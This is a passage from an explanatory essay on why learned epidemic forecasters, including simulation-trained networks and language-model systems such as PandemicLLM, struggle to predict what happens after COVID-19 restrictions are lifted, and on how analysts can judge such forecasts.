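- They multiply transmission by a constant between 0.2 and 0.6.
- They end once cases have stayed below a lower threshold for a set number of days. Some simulations also have a maximum duration of 60 to 120 days.

When restrictions end, the simulator's transmission multiplier returns to 1, so transmission rises overnight by a factor of between 1.7 and 5. Nobody in the simulation stays at home out of caution or resumes old habits gradually. Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026) acknowledge in *Reservoir* that their simulator lacks "risk-driven behavior change". It therefore produces many reopenings, but nearly all are alike in the most important respect, which is how people behave once restrictions end. They resemble the scenarios for England in July 2021 in which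 a sudden return to normal mixing produced some of the highest projected peaks.

The simulator also changes the underlying transmission rate at random, up to four times in an outbreak, which could in principle imitate changes in behaviour. But for respiratory diseases the rate always lies between 0.2 and 0.235 a day, so a change can raise it by at most 18%. The narrow range also limits the basic reproduction number, which reaches at most about 2.35 with the recovery rates used, before the effects of seasons and superspreading are included. Estimates for the UK in March 2020 ran from about 2.5 to 4.

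Most simulated reopenings also happen when cases are low. Real governments may reopen on a schedule or under political pressure, as many US states did in May 2020. England removed most of its remaining rules in July 2021 during a Delta wave.

Mantis is designed to give unconditional forecasts and takes no policy input, so a government cannot use it to predict what would happen if schools reopened next Monday. At best, the network can infer from the curve that restrictions may be in force and allow for the chance that they will end soon. Its estimate of that chance comes from the simulator's thresholds, even when a planner knows the actual reopening date.

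Mantis did well as a general forecaster. Dudley and colleagues tested it on weekly COVID-19 deaths in US states from April 2020 to November 2021 and tried to give it only the data available at the time of each forecast. The evaluation by Cramer and colleagues covered nearly the same period. Both errors in the table are relative to the baseline's.

| Model | Relative absolute error | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
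|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.65 | 0.63 | 91% |
| Hub ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.67 | 0.63 | 93% |
| LSTM retrained on real data at each forecast | 1.37 | 1.54 | 70% |

This is impressive because the network had never seen real data on any disease. The same network's error was 262% higher when the team trained it only on the COVID-19 data available by each date instead of on simulations. Early in the pandemic, a large network therefore learned more from many imperfect simulations than from a few real examples.

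The evaluation period includes the first reopenings of 2020 and those of spring 2021, but the figures are averages over all weeks and states. The hub ensemble's coverage averaged a similar 90% but fell below 80% during the waves in North Dakota and Florida, so the 91% for Mantis may not hold after restrictions end. The team also built the simulator after seeing the pandemic's waves, so although Mantis could not memorise the death counts, its designers knew what kinds of curve it would have to forecast.

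Good results on simulated epidemics are even weaker evidence. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) compared a conventional epidemic model with a neural network built on compartmental equations. The team trained the network once, over a set range of times and parameters, and reused it for every forecast. The conventional model was more accurate than the network on synthetic epidemics but less accurate on the real one, possibly because the real data departed from the equations, which constrained the conventional model more tightly. SL-BiLEM could also do worse on real epidemics than on simulated ones, and its estimates of policy effects have been checked against known answers only in simulations.

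To improve the simulator for this purpose, a modeller could let contacts between people recover over a random period after each simulated reopening, from days to many months, and train a network that also receives the policy as an input. The network's prediction intervals after a reopening would then include uncertainty about behaviour. However, their width would depend on the range of periods the modeller chose, much as the interval width in Qian and colleagues' model depended on its prior. Running millions of simulations can establish the effects of that assumption precisely but cannot test whether it is true.

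### Reading policies as text: PandemicLLM

Two policies with the same strictness score may differ in details the score omits, such as their exceptions, enforcement and accompanying advice. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes PandemicLLM, which is meant to use these details. It forecasts with a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text.

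According to the survey *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), the system builds a structured prompt from four kinds of input: the characteristics of a place, the recent course of the epidemic, public health policies, and genomic surveillance, which tracks circulating variants. The team fine-tuned the language model (trained it further on examples of the task) to predict the trend in hospitalisations one and three weeks ahead. The model predicts one of several ordered categories rather than a number of patients.

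Du and colleagues tested the system retrospectively in all 50 US states over 19 months and report that it outperformed existing models and captured the impact of emerging variants. Text is useful here because laboratories and other countries may describe how a new variant spreads before it causes many local cases. A model that uses these reports can adjust its forecasts earlier than one that uses only case counts.

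A model that forecasts well when a new variant appears may still forecast poorly at a first reopening. A report on a variant can include an estimate of the unknown quantity, such as how much faster the variant spreads, whereas a reopening order lists the rules that will end but not how much people will change their behaviour. Text could provide that information only if it included evidence such as surveys or experience from places that had already reopened.

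Forecasting in categories, and only three weeks ahead, also limits how useful the forecasts are after a reopening. Because hospital admissions lag behind infections, a three-week forecast covers little more than the start of the reopening's effect. If the highest category has no upper limit, it may include both a 50% rise and a fivefold rise, which a hospital would prepare for very differently. Evaluators can still test the probabilities by checking whether categories given a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time.

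The language model in the preprint *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (April 2024) was quite possibly trained on text that described the outcomes it was tested on. By then, the training text for language models typically included years of news about the pandemic. A model is unlikely to have memorized the trend in Ohio in a particular week. But if its training text reported that Omicron filled hospitals in January 2022 and that admissions then fell quickly, it can predict both without having learned how variants or policies affect admissions. Withholding later case counts from the prompt does not remove this information. A clean test would use only weeks after the last text in the training data, or invented epidemics.

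*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) takes the second approach and tests how well language models forecast simulated epidemics, including the results of interventions. The table shows some of the scores on the intervention questions; lower scores are better. The capability index measures a model's general ability.

| Language model | Capability index | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 0.178 |
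| GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 | 0.213 |
| Opus 5 | 161.5 | 0.329 |
| Fable | 162.5 | 0.509 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 156.8 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 146.5 | 0.810 |

Fable had the highest capability index of the twelve models tested, but seven of the others had better intervention scores, so general ability is evidently an unreliable guide to how well a model predicts the effects of interventions. Memory of real outbreaks cannot explain the scores, but the scores measure only how well a model predicts the simulator's response to an intervention, and real people may respond differently.

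SL-BiLEM uses a language model only to read policy documents and record the date, type and strictness of each measure. Epidemic equations then make the forecast. On 50 documents labelled by hand, the language model's strictness scores were off by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.24 for a program that followed fixed rules. Compared with forecasts based on hand-made labels, errors were 14% higher with the language model's labels, 43% higher with the fixed-rule program's labels and 116% higher with no policy information.

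This division of labour loses some information because the text must again be reduced to a few numbers, but an epidemiologist can inspect and correct those numbers before the forecast is made. It also gives the language model much less opportunity to use remembered outcomes, although hindsight could still affect its ratings of how strict a policy was.

### Pretraining on many other time series

Chronos-2 and TimesFM are general forecasting networks that can be applied to epidemics, among many other uses. Their developers trained them on large collections of time series so that they can forecast a new series without being trained on it first.

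*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared TimesFM and Chronos-2 with 13 other methods on 40 epidemic datasets, 21 of them on COVID-19. TimesFM had the best average rank, 2.21 out of 15, at the longest horizons, which were 30 days for daily data, 12 weeks for weekly data and 24 months for monthly data. Chronos-2 ranked best at the two shorter horizons, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Their advantage over the other methods was clearest for diseases that spread through the air or droplets. Simpler machine-learning methods often did better for diseases such as dengue, whose outbreaks are more irregular.

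Earlier results for this kind of model were less favourable. Dudley and colleagues tried the original Chronos and another general network while evaluating Mantis, but left both out of the comparison because neither was competitive. Chronos-2 is newer, but Panja and colleagues also compared it with different methods. They ran these mostly with default settings and included no model with epidemiological equations. Their results show that general pretraining beats training a standard network on one short series, but not that it beats a specialised epidemic model.

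*Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025), which introduced CAPE, argues that general pretraining is not enough because diseases progress through different stages. CAPE therefore learned from both simulated outbreaks and historical data on many diseases, which could reduce its dependence on any one simulator.

EpiCastBench does not test how well models forecast after a change of policy. The models receive only past case counts, and the benchmark neither selects test periods by policy nor reports their results separately by policy. A few test periods may happen to include a reopening. The British series ends on 1 August 2020 and the Spanish one on 24 May 2020, when both countries were easing their first lockdowns. If the test periods come from the end of each series, these two would be worth examining individually, but they have little influence on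 an average over 40 datasets. The benchmark also scores only single-number forecasts, so it does not show whether the models' prediction intervals would widen under an unfamiliar policy.

The datasets were public before the benchmark appeared, so the networks may have been pretrained on some of them or on closely related series. PandemicLLM has the same problem, though here the data are numerical.

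A forecaster without a policy input can still help evaluate a policy after the fact. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues used pretrained models to estimate the effect of tighter restrictions in Italy during the Alpha wave of 2021. One way to do this is to forecast cases using data from before the change, then compare the forecast with the cases that followed. The difference includes the policy's effect, the effects of anything else that changed, and any forecast error.

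The same method could measure the effect of a reopening afterwards. Before a reopening, it can forecast only what would happen if the restrictions stayed, not what would happen if they were lifted.

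## Why data from the restricted phase do not settle what follows

Modellers in 2020 and 2021 used very different methods, but most fitted their models mainly to periods when governments were imposing or keeping restrictions, then used them to project what would happen when restrictions ended. The table compares the main cases. The last two rows are short-term forecasts that had to allow for whatever policy followed.

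| Case | Data it was fitted to | Question | Behaviour of the interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHME death curve, April 2020 | Deaths under restrictions | US deaths by 4 August if distancing continued | 59,343–114,228, with a width based on errors under restrictions | 156,311 deaths |
| Cognizant's network, May 2020 | Cases while restrictions were mostly tightening or constant | Italy's cases if all restrictions ended at once | Widened greatly, partly because cases were growing | Italy did not do this |
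| Compartmental Gaussian process, May 2020 | Deaths in 170 countries up to 8 May | UK deaths under the government's plan | Published only as shading | About 16 to 23 deaths a day in August, against about 200 projected |
| US Scenario Modeling Hub, spring 2021 | US data up to 27 March 2021 | Cases and deaths under four scenarios | Main published range covered only the middle half of projections | Smaller spring wave than projected, then an unforeseen Delta wave |
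| Warwick model, July 2021 | English data up to early July | Admissions after Step 4 | Narrower for one path of behaviour than across all paths | A long plateau, close to the slower scenarios |
| US Forecast Hub ensemble, November 2020 | The latest data each week | State cases one week ahead | Too narrow | Fewer than half of outcomes inside the 95% intervals |
| FluSight ensemble, 2022–23 | Ordinary seasons and a few recent data on admissions | Influenza admissions one week ahead | Far too narrow during the steep rise | 86% of outcomes inside over the season, 29% in the worst week |

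None of the three cases from spring 2020 cleanly tests a learned forecaster's interval after a first reopening. Looking at how transmission and behaviour changed when restrictions ended is a more useful way to find out why such forecasts are hard.

### Two rules that agree until restrictions end

Suppose the reproduction number depends on both official restrictions and voluntary caution:

R = 3 × (1 − a × s) × (1 − b × c)

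Here s is the strictness of the restrictions and c is the level of caution, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are 0 before the epidemic and 1 under lockdown. The constants a and b are the largest cuts in transmission that restrictions and caution can achieve. The table compares two rules that a modeller might fit.

| Rule | Before the epidemic | Under lockdown | Restrictions end, caution stays |
|---|---|---|---|
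| a = 0.7, b = 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Both rules fit the past data perfectly. Once restrictions end, cases in an SEIR model with a three-day exposed period and a five-day infectious period would double about every four days under the first rule and about every twelve days under the second.

Many other rules fit equally well, because any pair with (1 − a) × (1 − b) = 0.3 gives 0.9 under lockdown. Their predictions for lifting range from 3 down to 0.9, depending on b. Another two months of lockdown data would help estimate the product more precisely but would not help separate its two factors.

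Data from the weeks in which restrictions were tightening are of limited help in telling the two rules apart. If s and c were both 0.5 for a while, the first rule would give a reproduction number of 1.95 and the second 1.8, a difference that very good data could detect. But nobody measures caution on this scale, and if its true level was 0.375 rather than 0.5, the second rule would also give 1.95.

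Cognizant's network and the compartmental Gaussian process had no input for people's caution, so they attributed whatever effect it had mostly to the restrictions, as the first rule does.

Caution and restrictions did not increase at exactly the same time. *A realistic agent-based simulation model for COVID-19 based on a traffic simulation* (Müller, Balmer and colleagues, 2020) found from mobile-phone data that people in Berlin had mostly changed their behaviour before the official ban on contacts took effect. Such a gap could in principle separate the two effects, but estimates of the reproduction number are not precise enough in time. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* (Huisman, Scire and colleagues, 2022) examined 19 European countries that had a lockdown in spring 2020. In 15 of them, the reproduction number was clearly above one before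 the lockdown. In Austria and Switzerland, the estimate fell below one four and five days after the lockdown began, respectively. Because the method smooths case counts over 21 days, the study could not rule out that the true value had fallen below one before the lockdown. For Germany, the answer depended on whether the study used the dates of symptoms or of case reports.

The effects of individual restrictions are also hard to separate, because governments tended to impose several at once. *The impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on SARS-CoV-2 transmission across 130 countries* reports results from many versions of a regression on 13 categories of measures, including economic support. Evidence of an effect on transmission was strong for school closures and limits on internal movement. It was also strong for workplace closures, income support and debt relief in analyses that did not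 account for how intense each measure was.

A modeller needs data from a period when restrictions and caution changed separately to tell the two rules apart. In many countries, the first long period of this kind was the reopening itself. In Germany, the reduction in people's mobility from 26 April to 10 May 2020, after the strict lockdown had ended, was still about two thirds as large as during the lockdown, according to *Effects of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Related Contact Restrictions in Germany*.

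When people began to move around more, they did not spread the virus as much as they had at the same level of mobility before. *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission* (Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues, 2021) compared phone-based mobility data with the reproduction number, inferred from deaths, in 52 countries up to October 2020. The relation between the two changed in 42 of them, typically around the time governments relaxed strict measures. In the UK, mobility at first had to fall by 43% to bring the reproduction number below one, but after the change a fall of 18% was enough. If the initial reproduction number was 3, the old relation would imply a value of about 1.9 after an 18% fall. Nouvellet and colleagues attribute the difference to continued distancing of other kinds, which mobility data do not record.

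In the countries where the relation changed, mobility explained a median of 74% of the variation in the reproduction number before the change and 30% after it. Part of this drop is probably a statistical effect, because the reproduction number fell steeply in March and varied less later, so noise made up a larger share of the variation. But the drop still suggests that even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of future mobility would have performed poorly after the first reopenings.

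### Lifting is not imposing in reverse

A modeller without data on lifting restrictions may assume that lifting them undoes the effect of imposing them. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *The temporal association of introducing and lifting non-pharmaceutical interventions*, studied both changes in 131 countries, using data up to 20 July 2020. They divided each country's timeline into phases in which all eight kinds of restriction stayed the same, giving 790 phases in total. For each of the first 28 days after a change, they divided the reproduction number by its value on the last day of the previous phase. They then used a regression on the logarithm of this ratio to estimate the separate effects of introducing and lifting each restriction.

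The clearest difference was that the reproduction number changed more slowly after restrictions were lifted than after they were introduced. After governments introduced a restriction, the number took a median of 8 days to fall by 60% of its largest reduction (interquartile range 6 to 9 days). After they lifted one, it took a median of 17 days to rise by 60% of its largest increase (interquartile range 14 to 20 days).

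The sizes of the effects are less certain. The table uses figures from Public Health Ontario's *Review of “The temporal association of introducing and lifting non-pharmaceutical interventions”* (2021) and adds the ratio that would exactly reverse the effect of introducing each intervention.

| Restriction | Ratio 28 days after introducing (95% interval) | Exact reversal | Ratio 28 days after lifting (95% interval) |
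|---|---|---|---|
| School closure | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) | 1.18 | 1.24 (1.00–1.52) |
| Workplace closure | 0.87 (0.73–1.03) | 1.15 | 1.01 (0.83–1.25) |
| Ban on public events | 0.76 (0.58–1.00) | 1.32 | 1.21 (0.97–1.50) |
| Public transport closure | 0.99 (0.84–1.18) | 1.01 | 1.04 (0.85–1.27) |
| Limits on internal movement | 0.93 (0.79–1.10) | 1.08 | 1.13 (0.94–1.37) |
| Limits on international travel | 1.08 (0.85–1.38) | 0.93 | 0.98 (0.68–1.40) |

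The table omits stay-at-home orders and bans on gatherings of more than ten people. The review reports the same 3% reduction, with the same interval, for introducing each measure. However, the abstract in the University of Edinburgh's record gives a reduction of 7% or more for stay-at-home orders, so one set of the review's figures may be a copying error. Reopening schools and lifting the ban on such gatherings (a ratio of 1.25) were the only relaxations with a statistically significant effect.

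In the table, every interval for the effect of lifting a restriction includes an exact reversal of the effect of imposing it. The study therefore does not show that lifting changes transmission by more or less than imposing does, only that the change takes about twice as long. This difference in timing alone can mislead a forecaster, because a model fitted to lockdowns would place most of the increase in transmission in the first week or so after a reopening. Ten days with little increase would then look like evidence that the reopening was harmless.

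The slow response probably reflects what people did rather than the way Li and colleagues estimated the reproduction number. They found similar delays when they applied the same regression to workplace visits and time spent at home. The Warwick team also found that people in England relaxed much more slowly than they had become cautious.

Stay-at-home orders and transport closures tended to come last and end first, while schools and public events closed early and reopened late. As many countries reopened, they therefore passed through combinations of restrictions that they had already had in March. A model that receives only the current restrictions cannot distinguish this reopening from the earlier closing.

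The study is limited because its estimates are averages over very different countries, many restrictions changed together, and the analysis could not account for changes in testing. The data also end before the variants and vaccines of 2021.

Huisman and colleagues followed 170 countries for longer, up to May 2021, and compared weekly changes in the stringency of restrictions with changes in the reproduction number up to two weeks later. In Europe, the reproduction number fell when governments tightened restrictions, and it fell further after larger changes. When governments relaxed restrictions, the results varied widely on every continent. They suggest that lifting restrictions does not restore the original situation, because testing, contact tracing, quarantine and public awareness remain. But if most of the effect takes 17 days to appear, a two-week window would miss much of it, so some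 of the variation may come from the study's design.

The changes can be irregular, as they were during England's staged reopening in 2021. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England’s roadmap out of lockdown* estimated the reproduction number from repeated surveys of infection in the population.

| Period | Reproduction number | Change from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 0.76 | × 0.71 |
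| Schools reopen (Step 1a) | 1.39 | × 1.82 |
| Small groups may meet outdoors (Step 1b) | 0.39 | × 0.28 |
| Shops and outdoor hospitality reopen (Step 2) | 1.07 | × 2.71 |
| Indoor hospitality reopens (Step 3) | 1.28 | × 1.20 |

Meeting outdoors cannot have cut transmission by 72%. The Easter school holiday, which began within days of Step 1b, and vaccination are more likely causes. A learned forecaster given only the dates of the steps would treat Step 1b as highly protective and Step 2 as dangerous.

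### Few infections, little information

A model can learn about transmission only from new infections, and there are few of them after a successful lockdown. Suppose the contact rate rises by 10% and this adds about 10% to the next week's infections. With 10,000 infections a week, the rise adds about 1,000, while chance alone moves the total by about 100. With 100 infections a week, the rise adds about 10, which is no larger than the variation due to chance, so the change cannot be detected from a single week's data. Clusters of infection would make it even harder to detect.

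In *A model learning framework for inferring the dynamics of transmission rate*, Ziarelli, Pagani and colleagues (2024) saw the effect in artificial epidemics. Their model combines a small neural network with SEIR equations. The network uses the temperature and a number representing the epidemic wave to calculate how the contact rate changes from day to day. The equations turn the contact rate into weekly cases, and training compares only those cases with the data. The team generated the epidemics from a known formula, so it could check the learned contact rate against the true one.

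After the peak, the learned rates became less accurate and were flatter than the true ones. Hardly anyone was still infected, so very different contact rates produced almost the same case counts. The model did worst on epidemics that declined from the start, for which the number representing the wave was "hardly identifiable".

The training procedure probably made this worse. Its last stage minimised squared errors in case counts, so that the model would get the height of the peak right. A 10% error in a week with 10,000 cases then counts 10,000 times as much as one in a week with 100 cases. Another objective could give the late weeks more weight, but it would also give more weight to their noise.

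Ziarelli and colleagues then applied the model to ten influenza seasons in Italy. They trained it 20 times from different random starting points, and the resulting contact rates differed more late in the season. The learned rate also kept rising while the outbreak was fading. The true rate is unknown, but an error of this kind would have little visible effect while few people are infected. It would matter if cases started to grow again.

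These epidemics involved no restrictions, so they are only an analogy for a lockdown. The analogy is closest for a country that waits until cases are very low, because data from the weeks just before it reopens are then least informative. It is weaker for England in July 2021, which had many infections when Step 4 went ahead.

Forecast intervals can narrow even when what follows remains uncertain. When Castro and colleagues fitted their compartmental model to Spanish data from after the April 2020 peak, the intervals looked narrower than before the peak, but active cases moved away from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. The predicted date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months, and more days of data did not always reduce that uncertainty.

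### People respond to risk and to policy

Unlike the weather, an epidemic changes course if enough people protect themselves. As the epidemic modeller Alessandro Vespignani says of the weather, "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway" (Northeastern University, 2025). More deaths make people more careful, which reduces infections, but people may relax again once deaths fall. The number of infections during a decline therefore depends on caution that may not last.

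In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) compared three ways to represent people's behavior in an SEIR model. They fitted each version to weekly deaths from the first COVID-19 wave in nine places, including London, New York and Santiago de Chile.

- The first version takes behaviour from Google's mobility data. If overall mobility is 40% below normal, it multiplies transmission by 0.6², or 0.36.
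- The second adds a group of cautious people who are less likely to catch the infection. People join the group faster when more deaths occurred the day before, and leave it faster when more of the population is healthy.
- The third multiplies transmission by 1 / (1 + ξ × D + ψ × T), where D is the previous day's deaths and T is all deaths so far. The constants ξ and ψ set how strongly people react.

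All three versions reproduced the general shape of the wave. In forecasts up to four weeks ahead, the version with a cautious group, which used a formula for behaviour, did about as well as the version that used mobility data, with a median relative WIS of 0.64 compared with 0.67. The third version scored 0.83. One reason the mobility data gave no advantage may be that forecasts had to assume mobility would stay at its last observed value, which it does not do when a country reopens.

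Although the three versions fit the data similarly well, they could imply very different epidemics. For Santiago, the mobility version estimated a basic reproduction number of 4.20, while the other two gave 1.87 and 1.77. If everyone returned to normal, 76% of the population would need to be immune to keep infections from growing if the number were 4.20, but only 47% if it were 1.87. The three estimates for London were much closer, at 2.54, 2.77 and 2.38. The confounding in the invented example therefore also occurs in real data, and its size varies from place to place.

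None of the three versions separates voluntary changes in behaviour from those that governments ordered, so none can predict what happens if the orders end but people remain cautious. Unlike Cognizant's network, the third version can distinguish a population that has been through a deadly wave from one that has not, because it tracks total deaths, which never fall. But it was the least accurate forecaster of the three, so this simple form of memory was not enough.

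Leaving behaviour out of a model altogether also causes errors. In *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2025) used data from 30 US locations to compare a constant-transmission model with three in which transmission falls as deaths rise. They conclude that standard models misestimate both how transmissible a disease is and how many people it eventually infects.

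Economists had met a more general form of the problem in the 1970s. Their models used parameters fitted to past data to predict next year's economy from this year's, and governments also used them to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected that these parameters summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If the government adopts a new policy, people change how they decide, and the old parameters no longer apply. Economists now call this the Lucas critique. Lucas was mainly arguing against the belief that, because inflation and unemployment had moved in opposite directions in the past, permanently higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment.

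*Challenges of integrating economics into epidemiological analysis* applies the critique to pandemics. A school closure limits what people can do, but it also changes what they expect to happen next, so its past effect may not recur. In the invented example, c therefore depends on why s changes. Caution falls if people take the end of a lockdown as a sign that the danger has passed, but it may rise if they think the government has given up protecting them, and lockdown data contain neither reaction.

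Lucas argued that the economic models' success in short-term forecasting was unrelated to their value for comparing policies. Forecasters regularly refitted their equations and corrected them for recent errors, which kept next quarter's forecast accurate while the underlying relations drifted. Cognizant's frequent retraining and the reweighting of the influenza ensembles were adjustments of the same kind. They can improve next week's forecast, but this is not evidence that the model would correctly predict the effect of a policy absent from its data.

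The Lucas critique implies that parameters may change but does not establish by how much, and Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. The critique applies to the contact rate, but not to parameters that do not depend on expectations. The time between infection and infectiousness, for example, is largely biological, so a compartmental model can carry it over from lockdown to reopening.

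People and governments may also respond to the forecast itself. Suppose a forecast of f hospital admissions a day makes people careful enough that the actual number is 3,000 − 0.5 × f. A forecast of 3,000, which would be right if nobody reacted, leads to 1,500 admissions. It looks badly wrong afterwards, although it may have prevented half of the admissions. Only a forecast of 2,000 comes true. In a real case, England postponed Step 4 after a warning. A learned forecaster trained on such a history has data only on what followed the warnings.

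### Immunity, season and variants

Other influences on transmission change over the same weeks as restrictions. Suppose a reopening in June raises transmission by 50%, while summer weather lowers it by 20% and new immunity lowers it by 10%. The reproduction number rises by only 8%, since 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.08. A forecaster that attributes the whole change to the reopening will learn that reopening barely raises transmission. If the same country closes again and reopens in October, as the summer reduction wears off (a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25), the reproduction number could rise by 88% (1.5 × 1.25), assuming no further change in immunity.

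Several years of data do not necessarily solve this. Ziarelli and colleagues could not clearly determine the effect of temperature on influenza in Italy because every season in their data ran through the same months and had similar temperatures. Countries in the same region that reopen at the same time of year give a forecaster equally little variation to learn from.

A new variant may be easier to identify, because laboratories can measure its share of infections. Gozzi and colleagues warn that, without such data, a model that infers behaviour from the course of the epidemic can wrongly attribute the effects of a more transmissible variant or a reporting error to a change in behaviour. Warwick's estimates of caution in England could be wrong for this reason.

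### Where the cases differ

The IHME death curve could not represent the lifting of restrictions, so no amount of additional data would have made it predict a resurgence. We also can't learn the effect of reopening from the curve's failure in the summer of 2020, because it contained no estimate of that effect.

Cognizant's network and the compartmental Gaussian process could represent the lifting of restrictions, but their teams had almost no data on its effect. Data from later reopenings could have improved both models. The models would still have needed an input that records what a population has been through, or the new data would have mixed with data from the start of the epidemic.

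The compartmental models of 2021 had a suitable structure but some wrong inputs. For example, Warwick's model used wrong values for caution and vaccine protection, and the US scenarios left out the Delta variant. The teams could correct these inputs without rebuilding the models.

The distinction is imperfect because the English models' central scenarios also left out people's response to rising infections. Warwick's scenarios with slower relaxation came close to the observed level of admissions without that response, so a good match with the data does not show whether a model had the wrong speed of relaxation or lacked a mechanism.

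## How to use a forecast for a policy with few precedents

Suppose a learned model forecasts for a health ministry that if all restrictions end on 1 June, daily hospital admissions will rise from 100 to 3,000 by 10 August, with a 90% interval of 2,000 to 4,500. Nobody can test this forecast before the ministry has to decide, but an analyst can find out what the model could have learned about reopening, which uncertainties its interval leaves out and which decisions the forecast can still support.

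### Count the reopenings, then measure the distance

The analyst should first count the reopenings in the training data that resemble the planned one and happened early enough for the data to include their effect on admissions. Counting days instead would overstate the evidence. The 40 days after one country's reopening share a variant, a season and a public mood, so they are closer to one example than to 40. Several neighbouring countries that reopened in the same fortnight may also together add little more than one example.

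Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's past errors into intervals, gives the minimum number of past errors needed for an interval to contain the outcome with a given probability. It assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. With n past errors, the next one then has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the largest. An interval that extends by the largest past error on each side of the forecast therefore contains the outcome with probability n / (n + 1).

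| Comparable past reopenings | Coverage of an interval as wide as the largest error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

A 90% interval needs at least nine comparable reopenings, unless the modeller assumes the errors follow a particular distribution, such as the normal. If there are only three, the analyst should ask which distribution the modeller assumed.

The analyst should next check how much the planned reopening differs from past ones. The comparison should cover the restrictions being lifted, recent infections, immunity, season, variant and time spent under lockdown. The analyst measures the distance from each reopening, including the planned one, to the most similar past reopening other than itself. If this distance is larger for the planned reopening than for almost any past one, the forecast is an extrapolation. The distance has to account for combinations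 of conditions, since a combination may be new even when each condition is familiar. It should also include conditions that are not among the model's inputs, such as an earlier lockdown, because the model's measure of similarity leaves them out.

A large distance from the training data is a warning, but it does not predict how badly an interval will fail. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight tasks on supply-chain data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks. Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77 percentage points, and the size of the drop was almost unrelated to the measured size of the shift.

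The loss was more closely related to how much a model relied on a single input. In the three tasks where the loss exceeded 70 points, one input accounted for about half of the total input importance. The pattern had exceptions, and it was much weaker for neural networks than for the decision-tree models that Lee mainly studied. It doesn't provide a test for epidemic forecasters, but it does suggest asking what would happen to a forecast if the meaning of its main input changed, as it did for mobility in many countries after the first lockdowns.

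### Find out which errors set the width

A forecast interval calibrated on past errors reflects the conditions in which the model made those errors. IHME's errors, for example, came from places that were tightening or keeping restrictions. The analyst should ask how often the intervals contained the actual outcome, counting only periods after reopenings, and how many reopenings that figure is based on.

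Even very recent forecast errors can be out of date after a policy change. In *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts*, Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020) forecast deaths in US counties up to two weeks ahead and set the width of each interval by the largest relative error of the past five days. If the errors were exchangeable, the intervals would have 83% coverage. On average across counties, they contained more than 94% of cumulative counts two weeks ahead. But the error of a two-week forecast is known only two weeks after the forecast is made, so for the first two weeks after a reopening, every error in the calculation comes from a forecast made before the reopening. Deaths also lag behind infections, so the errors take still longer to reflect the change.

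Simulations can supply more errors for calibrating intervals, but the intervals' reliability then depends on which epidemics are simulated. *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression* (2026) introduces a method for estimating the parameters of epidemic models, with intervals calibrated on simulated outbreaks. Its 90% intervals had average coverage of about 90% across 88 test settings. According to the paper, a guarantee for a specific kind of problem would require a narrower calibration population. For a reopening, that population would have to contain realistic reopenings, including realistic behaviour.

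If the data contain a few real reopenings, the analyst can ask the modellers to refit the model without one of them or any later data, then forecast that reopening. They can repeat this for each reopening. Even if the forecast intervals contained the actual outcome in three out of three reopenings, the evidence would be weak, because intervals with a true coverage of only 50% would do this one time in eight.

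### Uncover the assumed behaviour

A forecast for a new policy needs a written statement of which rules end, when they end, and how quickly contacts and caution are assumed to change. A learned forecaster may have no input for behaviour, but the analyst can work out roughly what its forecast implies about behaviour.

In the ministry's example, admissions grow thirtyfold in 70 days, an average of about 5.0% a day. In an SEIR model with a three-day exposed period and a five-day infectious period, this corresponds to a reproduction number of about 1.42. If the reproduction number was 3 before the epidemic changed people's habits, the forecast implies that transmission will still be reduced by about half after all restrictions end. Immunity or summer weather may explain part of the reduction. The rest is an assumption that people will remain cautious, which the ministry can compare with surveys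 of what they plan to do.

The analyst should then obtain forecasts from models with different structures. Agreement among three neural networks trained on the same lockdown data adds little, because their training data has the same gap. A better comparison would include a compartmental model that treats caution as a separate parameter and another in which people respond to rising infections. Even agreement among these models would not prove the forecast right, since models with different equations may share an assumption about behaviour, as the English groups' central scenarios did in 2021.

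### Read the width as a growth ratio

The ministry's interval of 2,000 to 4,500 admissions corresponds to a narrow range of average daily growth factors, 1.044 to 1.056, or reproduction numbers of about 1.37 to 1.48. The interval looks wide mostly because small differences in growth compound over 70 days. A model trained on few reopenings has no basis for such precision about growth, and the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about how people will behave.

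A forecast interval that is wide even when expressed as a growth ratio may reflect a lack of knowledge, noisy reporting, or a limit that the modeller set in advance. A wide interval is not evidence that the policy is dangerous.

An interval can be narrow because many similar cases turned out alike, or because the method cannot detect unfamiliar cases. To tell these apart, the analyst can enter combinations of restrictions that no country has used and see whether the uncertainty about the next day's growth increases. If it hardly changes, the narrow interval for the ministry's own plan is not reassuring. If it increases, the method can recognise unusual restrictions but, like Cognizant's RIO, may still fail to recognise an unusual history.

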